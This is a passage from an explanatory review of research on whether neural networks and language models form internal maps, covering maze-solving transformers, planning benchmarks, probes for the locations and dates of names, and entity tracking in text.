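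The hybrid network doesn't fully fit this explanation. It also trained on random walks and generalised better as a result, but it remained just as dependent on the directions. This may be because it started from a network that already had a method, or because the training signals differed. The foraging network had to predict every step of a 120-step walk, while the other two were scored only on the final path, which averaged about four places. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of exploration from the effect of more feedback. It also doesn't show that the foraging network plans, because the reported tests required it to continue walks and close loops, not to find a route to a goal.

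The contrast resembles the one between place learning and response learning in rats, with two differences. First, a rat that has learned a response repeats a fixed turn out of habit, whereas the shortest-path network gets a new grid on every trial and computes a new route. Baumgartner and colleagues describe its method as continuous path integration. Second, a rat's knowledge of a maze lasts from day to day, while the foraging network's map of a grid exists only in the activations for that sequence.

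### Transformers that solve mazes

Training on shortest paths can also produce a map. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave small transformers a list of a maze's connections in random order, a start and a target, and trained them to output the shortest path. Their best network, like the shortest-path network above, was scored only on the path. On new 6-by-6 mazes, it produced exactly the right path 82 per cent of the time. It reached the target in 99 per cent of mazes but obeyed the walls in only 84 per cent, so in at least 15 per cent it reached the target by going through a wall.

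Linear probes could reconstruct almost the whole maze as early as the second layer, using only the activations at the token just before the path begins. During training, the network's ability to solve new mazes improved sharply at about the time the maze became easier to decode. The difference from Baumgartner and colleagues' result may come from the input, because the layout is explicit in a list of connections but has to be inferred from a walk.

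Researchers initially had trouble showing that such networks use this map, because edits based on linear probes didn't work well. Spies, Edwards and colleagues succeeded in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) by using sparse autoencoders to pick out separate features in the activations. They studied two transformers that solved 97 and 94 per cent of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer copied the two ends of each connection to the semicolon that followed it in the list. One network represented each connection with a single feature, while the other used two, one specific to the connection and one common to all semicolons. A linear probe finds only one direction, so it would mix these two features. Spies and colleagues think this explains the earlier failures.

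Turning on a connection's feature made the network choose a path as if that connection were in the maze. Turning a feature off was less effective, perhaps because the network could still read the connection from the original tokens. When the researchers turned on more connections than any training maze contained, the network still produced coherent paths, but it failed when they wrote the same connections into the prompt. Since it could plan with the extra connections once they were in its activations, its difficulty with bigger mazes seems to lie in reading a longer list.

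### Language models and planning tasks, 2023 to 2026

Unlike these transformers, which were trained only on mazes, a general language model has to plan in a layout that someone describes to it. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, tested eight models of the time on written versions of experiments that psychologists had run on people with images or videos. The tasks used six graphs, from simple branching corridors to densely connected clusters, and the nodes could represent rooms, people or objects.

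The simplest graph has six rooms. From the lobby, one path goes through rooms 1 and 3 to room 5, which contains $10. The other goes through rooms 2 and 4 to room 6, which contains $50. The table shows how each type of test changes this layout. It also gives GPT-4's average score on each type across all the graphs, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | Change | Best first room | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing by value | none | 2 | 0.58 |
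| New reward | room 5 now contains $100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| New connections | room 3 now leads to 6, and room 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Shortcut | a new room 7 leads straight to 6 | 7 | 0.56 |
| Detour | the usual door to 6 is blocked, but rooms 7 and 8 lead there | 7 | 0.55 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing between the first two rooms would often give the right answer. When the task was to reach a given place, GPT-4 scored 0.99 when the place was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three.

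The most telling errors came on the clustered graphs, where models invented connections, took long routes to nearby places, or went round in loops. Asked for the shortest path to a place in the next cluster, GPT-4 failed in all 30 attempts at its least random setting. Yet the models could list the individual connections correctly; they just couldn't reliably chain them together. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no ready-made planning ability, and that their successes on small graphs came from routes already spelled out in the prompt. Adding an instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-4's score on the shortcut test in the table to 1.00, though it didn't help when the shortcut involved teleporting.

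Later models do much better when they are told to reason step by step and given the maze in a suitable format. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on mazes from 5-by-5 to 9-by-9, presented either as a list of connections or as a grid of characters. On 5-by-5 mazes in list form, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86 per cent when told to reason step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost none when asked only for the path, but 78 per cent when told to reason first. With the character grid, Gemini's score fell to 34 per cent.

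The researchers take this gap as evidence against a robust spatial model, since format shouldn't matter to a system that has one. But format does affect whether the system can build the model in the first place, and Gemini may have misread the grid and then planned sensibly from the wrong layout. The scoring accepted only the reference path even though the mazes contained loops, but this applied to both formats and doesn't obviously explain the gap. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores aren't an upper limit for 2026.

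### Maps formed from the prompt alone

In 2025 Core Francisco Park and colleagues found that a language model can form a map of an invented world while it reads the prompt. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a lattice and gave the model a list of the words visited on a random walk. The words' ordinary meanings did not help predict the next one. After enough steps, the activations for the words came to reflect their positions in the lattice.

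Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced this in four open models. One of their measures compares the distances between neighbouring words with the distances between all words:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low $E$ means the activations follow the layout. Suppose four words form a line and each has a single activation. If the activations along the line are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 3 and those between all pairs to 20, so $E$ is 0.15. If they are 1, 3, 0 and 2, $E$ is 0.85.

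Lepori and colleagues then asked whether the models could use the map. In one experiment, they placed the walk either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The activations reflected the lattice about equally well in both cases. The models usually predicted a valid next word when the walk was in their own reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer.

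A second experiment tested whether models could use the map for a new task. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The best open models reached about 40 per cent accuracy on a 4-by-4 grid. Some of them exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The words' activations also reflected the lattice less well in the example pairs than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the maps "largely inert", meaning that a researcher can decode them but the model can't use them for the task.

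They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words formed a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given explicit coordinates, the two Gemini models were almost perfect. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often recognised that it was a grid, but the scoring didn't check whether they had put each word in the right place.

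Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) that worked examples in the prompt can make such maps more useful. They put up to 32 examples before the question, each with its own walk, pairs and correct answer. Each example assigned the words to the lattice differently, so the model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier layout. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested. It also rose when the examples came from graphs of a different shape.

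Including worked examples in the prompt changed which part of the activations the map appeared in and how much the answer depended on it. The examples didn't improve the map itself, since a probe could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with and without them. Matsutani and colleagues erased the map from the activations and compared the damage with that from erasing an unrelated part of the same size. The difference was generally larger with worked examples, which is direct evidence that the model was using the map more.

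Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the map moves to where later layers can read it, but the evidence for this is less direct. The activations shifted at nearly right angles to the map, which is weak evidence because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Probes trained with worked examples failed to read the map without them, which is stronger evidence. They also acknowledge that some of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as eliminating unlikely candidates.

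### An agent's picture of its grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal map with its moves. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved one square at a time towards a goal in grids from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15, with the entire grid shown as text in the prompt. Before the model began its written reasoning, a nonlinear probe correctly classified about 70 per cent of squares as wall, open, goal or the agent's own position. A linear probe reached only 39 per cent on the grid size where the nonlinear probe did best. The decoded maps put the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but showed walls poorly. After the reasoning, the nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the next move became easier to decode.

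Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the decoded one. The researchers infer that many of the model's errors came from a faulty picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. But the 58 per cent figure needs a baseline, because even a map with random errors would make some wrong moves look right, since one or two of the four possible moves are often optimal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid (about 87 per cent) better than the decoded map (82.5 per cent), so it must have had information that the probe missed.

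Some errors were closer to a learned habit than to planning from a bad map. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth collecting.

Editing the model's activations gave little evidence that the decoded map guides its moves. Edits to a single layer, at the tokens where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Since the prompt contains the full grid, the model may choose its moves directly from the grid tokens.

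## How do language models encode the places and dates of things?

The maps in the last set of experiments came from prompts and lasted only as long as the sequences that described them. Language models also learn about real places from their training text, where "Lyon" appears near "Rhône" much more often than near "Queensland". After training, a model's weights could encode where places are relative to each other, or only which names appear together. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the names of places that are close on a map also tend to appear close together in text.

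### A world map from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract an actual map from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They collected six sets of names with known positions in space or time, gave each name to the model, and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, using ridge regression. This method finds the weights $W$ that minimise

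$$\lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one name, and each row of $Y$ holds its true coordinates or date. The second term penalises large weights, which matters because the probe has between 4,096 and 8,192 weights per coordinate, enough to memorise many of its training examples.

The table gives R-squared on names the probes were not trained on, at a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

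| Names | Number | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

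Probe scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every dataset, with the biggest relative gain on the New York dataset, where many of the places are obscure. Nonlinear probes beat linear ones by at most 0.02 and sometimes did worse, so a weighted sum recovers nearly everything that a small nonlinear probe can. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

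### Coordinates or countries?

A high probe score doesn't show that a model represents coordinates. Suppose the model's activations encoded only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe for latitude could assign a weight of 36 to Japan's direction and −9 to Peru's, placing every location in the middle of its country. The countries' positions would then come from the probe's training labels, and the model itself would contain no map.

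Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by its proximity error, the share of all the probe's predictions that land closer to the place's true location than the prediction for that place. A perfect prediction scores 0, and chance is 0.5. With this measure, a 500 km error counts more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

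For the 70B model, the average error on places worldwide rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when their country was left out of the probe's training data. For places in New York, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43 when their borough was left out, which is not much better than chance. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents how places are arranged, while the probe memorises how to convert that arrangement into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of labels, such as "in southern Europe", could produce the same result.

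Leaving a century of historical figures out of the probe's training data hardly changed the error, which rose from 0.115 to 0.119. This was an easier test, because most of the missing centuries lay between two that the probe had trained on.

### Earlier maps and Marcus's objection

In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from text using latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on which words appear together. Louwerse later did something similar for Middle-earth with the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2021 Bastien Liétard and colleagues looked for city coordinates in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and found them no better than Word2Vec, a static word embedding. They concluded that the models had learned only limited geography. Gurnee and Tegmark thought this was probably because the models were small, with at most 345 million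 parameters. They also noted that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited this history in his reply to Gurnee and Tegmark. He had little doubt about their results but objected to their conclusion that language models learn "literal world models". He wrote that Dallas and Austin often appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so text will correlate with geography whether or not anything represents a map. He also pointed out that the published map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

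Ernest Davis, Marcus's frequent co-author, proposed asking the model how far one of those misplaced cities is from a city that the probe placed correctly. If the model works out distances from the positions that the probe decodes, its answer should contain the same error, and Davis was willing to bet that it wouldn't. This is a good test of whether the model uses the decoded map, but an answer without the error could mean either that the model doesn't use the map or that the probe misread a position that the model represents correctly.

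Any linear probe trained to output longitude as a number from −180 to 180 degrees has a break at the date line. Davis also objected to this break, but it alone is not evidence about the model.

In the abstract of the conference version, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) make a weaker claim, that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They conjecture, but haven't shown, that these ingredients support a fuller causal model used for inference. In doing so, they concede part of Marcus's objection. Whether the rest of the objection holds depends on how much of the map comes from word associations and on whether the model uses the map.

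### How word statistics produce waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how a map can arise from word associations. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and let $P_iP_j$ be what that probability would be if the two words were unrelated. Their measure of association is

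$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

For example, two words that occur together twice as often as expected by chance have an association of 1/1.5, or 0.67, close to the logarithm of 2 (0.69). Unrelated words have an association of zero.

Static word embeddings compress this table of associations. Karkada and others had already shown that training in effect finds the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a value to every word, and a word's vector lists its values from these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

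Karkada and colleagues then assume that for some groups of words, such as months, years or places, the association between two words depends only on the distance between the things they name. "March" would be associated with "May" as strongly as "August" is with "October". They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both words by the same amount doesn't change their association. Counts from Wikipedia fit the assumption well for months and years, and the association falls off roughly exponentially with distance.

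### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose the association between two months halves with every month that separates them. April is three months after one January and nine months before the next, so we add the contributions from both directions and from further trips round the year. For months 0 to 6 steps apart, the associations are then about 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03.

Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and consider a wave that completes $k$ cycles per year, so that month $s$ has the value $\cos(30^\circ ks)$. Like the waves on the rat's circular track, it is an eigenvector. The months $d$ steps before and after month $s$ are equally associated with it, and the average of their values is the original wave multiplied by $\cos(30^\circ kd)$. Sines behave in the same way. Adding up the contributions from every distance gives the eigenvalue, which for this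 table is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{0.6}{1 - 0.8\cos(30^\circ k)}$$

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Height of the wave in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A pattern with the same value for every month has an eigenvalue of 3, but it doesn't distinguish the months. The slowest waves, one cosine and one sine, come next. They put January at (0.57, 0), April at (0, 0.57), July at (−0.57, 0) and October at (0, −0.57), with the other months between them on a circle. These two waves account for about 43 per cent of the variation among the twelve vectors. The next pair completes two cycles a year, so it gives January and July the same values.

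A plot of only the two largest components will therefore show a circle, and adding a third will show that the circle ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

### Years, places and missing months

Historical years have a beginning and an end, so their waves don't fit a whole number of cycles and the curve stays open. The waves for places extend in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns expected for the 48 contiguous US states if association depended only on the distance between the states' centres. The main patterns in word embeddings and language models were similar to these, and their values changed slowly across the country.

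This theory can explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes worked. A probe for dates has to output a number that rises in a straight line with the year, and a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Each faster wave the probe can use improves the approximation. The theory also implies that places need more components than dates. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

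In another experiment, the researchers deleted every association between one month and another from the Wikipedia table and computed new embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the plot left out May, which has other meanings). The information came from associations with other words across the vocabulary. For example, "ski" goes with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not recover it.

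In this model, the time of year is a latent variable that affects how often many words occur, and the embedding recovers it from their co-occurrences. This complicates the choice Gurnee and Tegmark posed between superficial statistics and a model of the process that produced the data. Simple statistics can contain enough information about one part of that process for an algorithm that only compresses word counts to represent it well.

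The proofs cover only word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector. Language models match many of the predictions, but their representations also depend on context. For example, when a prompt made it clear that "May" meant the month, the circle of months became more regular from one layer to the next.

### The comparison with grid cells

These waves belong to the same mathematical family as the eigenvectors that Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed to explain grid cells. The table of months above is exactly 0.6 times the successor representation of a rat wandering at random round a circular track with twelve places, if each step of delay multiplies the weight of a visit by 0.8. The two tables therefore have the same eigenvectors, although one describes visits to places and the other describes words in text.

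Karkada and colleagues point out that these waves resemble grid cells. They suggest that any network trained to predict an animal's next position from its past trajectories, recorded as a series of landmarks, would develop them. This is plausible, since the waves require only a regular relation between distance and association, and some pressure to compress.

For the same reason, the resemblance is poor evidence that language models and brains share a mechanism for navigation. The word embeddings have no signal for movement and nothing that updates a position. Their waves appear along principal components, each of which combines all the numbers in a vector, while a grid cell's pattern appears in the firing of one neuron. Neither the theory nor the successor representation explains why a grid cell's lattice is triangular.

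### How much of the map is in static embeddings?

If word associations alone contain a map, a language model's probe scores should be compared with the scores probes can reach from those associations. Barenholtz (2026) made this comparison in *World Properties without World Models*, using two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, one of places worldwide and one of historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors and trained the same kind of probe on the same data split.

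The static vectors predicted coordinates with an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 reported for Llama-2. For year of death, the R-squared was 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84. Barenholtz also probed the input to Llama-2-7B's first layer, which at the last token is the fixed vector for the final piece of the name. The R-squared was 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, so even a fragment of a name contains considerable information about the place's location.

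To see what such a probe might be using, he looked for words whose vectors were most similar to those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western places were closer to words associated with American universities, such as "Purdue". None of these words refers to a longitude, but some correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

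Llama-2 still does much better than the averaged vectors. Barenholtz argues that most of its advantage comes from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Predicting the average location of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. To measure how well the models locate places within countries, he subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true values, then correlated the remainders. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe, a static embedding.

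This is partly because about 96 per cent of the variation in latitude lies between countries, so any large gain in R-squared has to come from there. Another of Barenholtz's results suggests that the main probe underestimates how much detail Llama-2 represents. He removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its overall R-squared was close to zero, but it ordered places within their countries better than the main probe did, with the correlation rising from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The main probe had presumably been fitted mostly to the large differences between countries. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so much of the detail isn't linearly available in static vectors.

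### Vectors for places instead of words

Some of the gap has a simpler cause. An average of word vectors can't show which of several places called London a text is about, or that the words in a name refer to a person. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. The table covers only the names that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model.

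| Representation | R-squared, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R-squared, year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
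| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The static article vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B on year of death. They also match Pythia's R-squared on coordinates, but their median error is about twice as large, so whether they have caught up depends on the measure. A few very large errors can lower R-squared substantially while barely changing the median, so Pythia probably places most names more precisely but gets some of them badly wrong.

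The comparison also favours the article vectors, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each one is tied to a specific place or person, whereas a language model has to infer which one a name refers to. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. He presents them as proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding, and says he is not claiming that language models lack world models. The largest transformer he tested has 7 billion parameters, so larger models may encode more than coarse sorting. Averaging word vectors, however, discards word order and probably understates what word associations can do.

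Li and colleagues proposed that a world model counts as learned only if no comparably simple function can extract the same facts from the input. By that standard, the static score is the baseline, and only Llama-2's improvement over it is evidence of a learned map. This improvement includes cutting the median error to less than a third of the article vectors' error and recovering the order of places within countries.

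### Why decoded maps don't extend to new continents

Barenholtz also left out whole continents, a harder test than Gurnee and Tegmark's, which left out countries. Probes on every representation, including Llama-2's, then predicted the missing coordinates less accurately than always guessing their average would have. A Llama-2 probe trained without the Americas was typically off by about 150 degrees of longitude there. When he left out blocks of history, the static word vectors scored −0.11 and −0.16, while Pythia and Llama-2 scored 0.11 and 0.19. The language models therefore have a small advantage in predicting dates that doesn't depend on training the probe on the same periods.

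The waves could explain these failures even if the model has a map. A probe fitted to part of the world finds a mixture of waves that approximates a straight line there, but the same mixture need not be straight elsewhere, so even a perfectly regular code made of waves could fail the continent test. Leaving out a country is easier because the probe has usually been fitted to its neighbours.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar limit in commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They subtracted the vectors of texts from opposite ends of a range to get an axis, then scored other texts by their similarity to it. On news from 2020 to 2025, such an axis could order dates between its two ends but not beyond them. The researchers suggest that the axis tracks changes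 in what the news is about rather than time itself.

For well-known places, they built each axis from only two pairs of names. With Google's text-embedding-004 model, scores on these axes correlated with latitude at 0.80 and with longitude at 0.94. Two pairs are far too few to teach a method where each country lies, so the objection that the probe learned the arrangement itself is much weaker here. Associations between words could still have produced the arrangement. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

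Feuerstein and colleagues also tested whether the encoding of longitude is continuous across the date line. For large cities from Tokyo eastwards across the Pacific to Manhattan, scores on the axis had a correlation of 0.93 with the cities' order. They consider this a hint of a circular code. The result shows that the embeddings have no obvious break where the probe's longitude values jump from 180 to −180, but three axes fitted to separate parts of the world don't establish that those parts form one loop.

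### Do models use these codes to answer questions?

Some of the evidence that models use dates and locations comes from single neurons. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes, and found some whose activity followed the location or date of a name. In the 7B model, one neuron's activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next token had to give the decade. Holding the neuron at different values changed the model's most probable decade in each of the three examples they show.

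They also set individual neurons to zero and looked for the text where this worsened the model's predictions most. With one "space neuron" disabled, the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna. Its penalty rose by 1.97, so the probability of the correct word fell to about a seventh of what it had been. Disabling another mainly affected predictions of the codes geographers use for climate types. These neurons matter for some predictions, but "in Europe" and "tropical" are closer to coarse labels than to coordinates. The examples are also the ten worst cases for each neuron, so they don't show how much it matters on average.

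Critics had called Gurnee and Tegmark's map only a correlation, so Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested the coordinates more directly in *More than Correlation*. In two older and smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, they adjusted a city's activations until the probe gave a different location, much as Li and colleagues had edited a model's representation of an Othello board.

In their first experiment, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Edits that brought the decoded location closer to the truth improved the classifier's accuracy, edits that moved it away reduced accuracy, and random changes had no effect. They then moved Tokyo's decoded location to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change its answer. Because the researchers trained the classifier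 themselves, these results show that later layers carry the edited location, but not whether the model uses it in its own predictions.

The second experiment tested GPT-Neo's own predictions. The researchers gave the model prompts of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and edited the city's activations in the twelfth layer. Edits that made the decoded location more accurate raised the share of correct answers by only 0.2 percentage points, while edits that made it less accurate lowered the share by about 50 points, to almost nothing.

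Chen and colleagues think the improvement was tiny because the model was already using nearly all the location information it could. That may be right, but a collapse is weak evidence for a map, because pushing activations further from their normal range can damage a model in many ways. They report a comparison with random changes for the classifier but not for these predictions. The evidence would be more convincing if the model named Argentina after the edit to Tokyo, or gave the distance from Buenos Aires to Lima when asked how far Tokyo is from Lima. This experiment would combine their method with the test Davis proposed, but none of these studies includes it.

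Karkada and colleagues cite work in which language models use wave-like codes for addition, including finding the month five months after November. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) studied spatial reasoning rather than the locations of real cities. Its linear probes reached an R-squared of at most 0.37 to 0.40, and replacing activations in the middle layers reliably moved the models' answers towards a different spatial outcome. But it describes the representations as fragmented and only weakly integrated into decisions, because they depended on the format of the task and did not persist across tasks.

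## Do language models build a mental model of what a text describes?

Suppose someone writes that the only thing in a chest is an old key, and then adds "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although the writer hasn't said so. A reader with a mental model of the scene has already updated it to include an empty chest. A reader who remembers only the sentences can still work out that the chest is empty, but does so only when the question comes up. A language model could do either, and a correct answer about the chest doesn't show which it did.

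### Beakers and keys

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for representations of the situation a text describes in the activations of BART and T5, two early transformers. They used two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld generates text adventures with rooms, containers and keys. They fine-tuned the models to continue these texts, then trained linear probes to recover the final state of each object from the activations.

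In Alchemy, the probe for a beaker used only the activations at the words that gave its initial contents. This can work because the encoders in BART and T5 process the whole text before the models generate anything, so activations for early words can reflect later ones. The table gives the percentage of objects, and of whole situations, for which every fact was right.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy: objects | Alchemy: situations | TextWorld: objects | TextWorld: situations |
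|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The advantage over the simpler methods is large in TextWorld but only about 10 points for single beakers in Alchemy. Most of this advantage came from training on ordinary text. T5 scored 74.1 per cent on beakers without fine-tuning on Alchemy, while the best network trained only on Alchemy scored 62.8 per cent.

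Li, Nye and Andreas tested whether the models use this information by editing it. They wrote two texts in which the beakers started with the same contents. Text A ended with an instruction that emptied beaker 1, and text B with one that emptied beaker 2. They then replaced text A's activations for the description of beaker 2 with those from text B. The edited activations correspond to a situation in which both beakers are empty, which neither text describes. T5's next instruction made sense in that situation 75 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the unedited activations from text A and 29 per cent for those from text B. For BART, the figures were 58, 20 and 16 per cent.

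The models therefore hold and use a rough record of the situation. However, the edit tested only whether a beaker was empty, in models that had trained further on artificial texts of the same kind. It also does not show whether the models' mistakes come from errors in this record.

### What is in each box

Another way to test for a mental model is to ask about the situation after several changes. Kim and Schuster (2023) gave language models a description of what several boxes contained, followed by changes to the contents, and asked what was in each box. Of the models tested without further training, only those in the GPT-3.5 series, which had trained on large amounts of computer code, could do this. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) followed this up with seven boxes and up to 12 changes. It separately scored the boxes that no change had affected,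 because a model can get those right by copying the initial description.

More recent work disputes the importance of code and size. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used natural stories instead of numbered boxes and found that models with fewer than a billion parameters could track entities. People were far from perfect at the same task. The artificial format of the earlier tests may therefore partly explain the failures.

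These scores don't show how the models find the answer. Most current language models, unlike BART and T5, compute each token's activations from that token and earlier ones only, so the activations for "Box 1" in the opening description can't change when a later sentence puts something in the box. The model has to record the new contents at a later token or work them out when asked about the box.

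Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models mostly work out what a box contains when the prompt asks about it, rather than keeping track as they read. Their prompts ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the final "the", a linear probe on CodeLlama-13B could tell whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives about 50. Probes for which box each object was in, regardless of the box named in the prompt, stayed below 30 per cent, where guessing gives about 12. The researchers also couldn't find the updated contents at the words describing the changes, and the layers didn't work through the changes one at a time. The model seemed to collect the relevant facts all at once, after the prompt had named the box.

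This method has a weakness. When a sentence describes removing an object, the model marks the object as removed without linking the mark to a particular box. This causes no errors in the original task, because no two boxes hold the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in other situations and wrote three new tests. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

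| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The hat is in Box 3. The text tells someone to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the mark from the activations restored the missing object in 59 to 74 per cent of these failures, so the mark was a cause of the errors. A person with a mental model of the boxes would not forget the pill in Box 3 just because someone had taken a different pill from Box 0. The larger model made far fewer of these errors, and almost none when the object came back.

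### Above, below and behind

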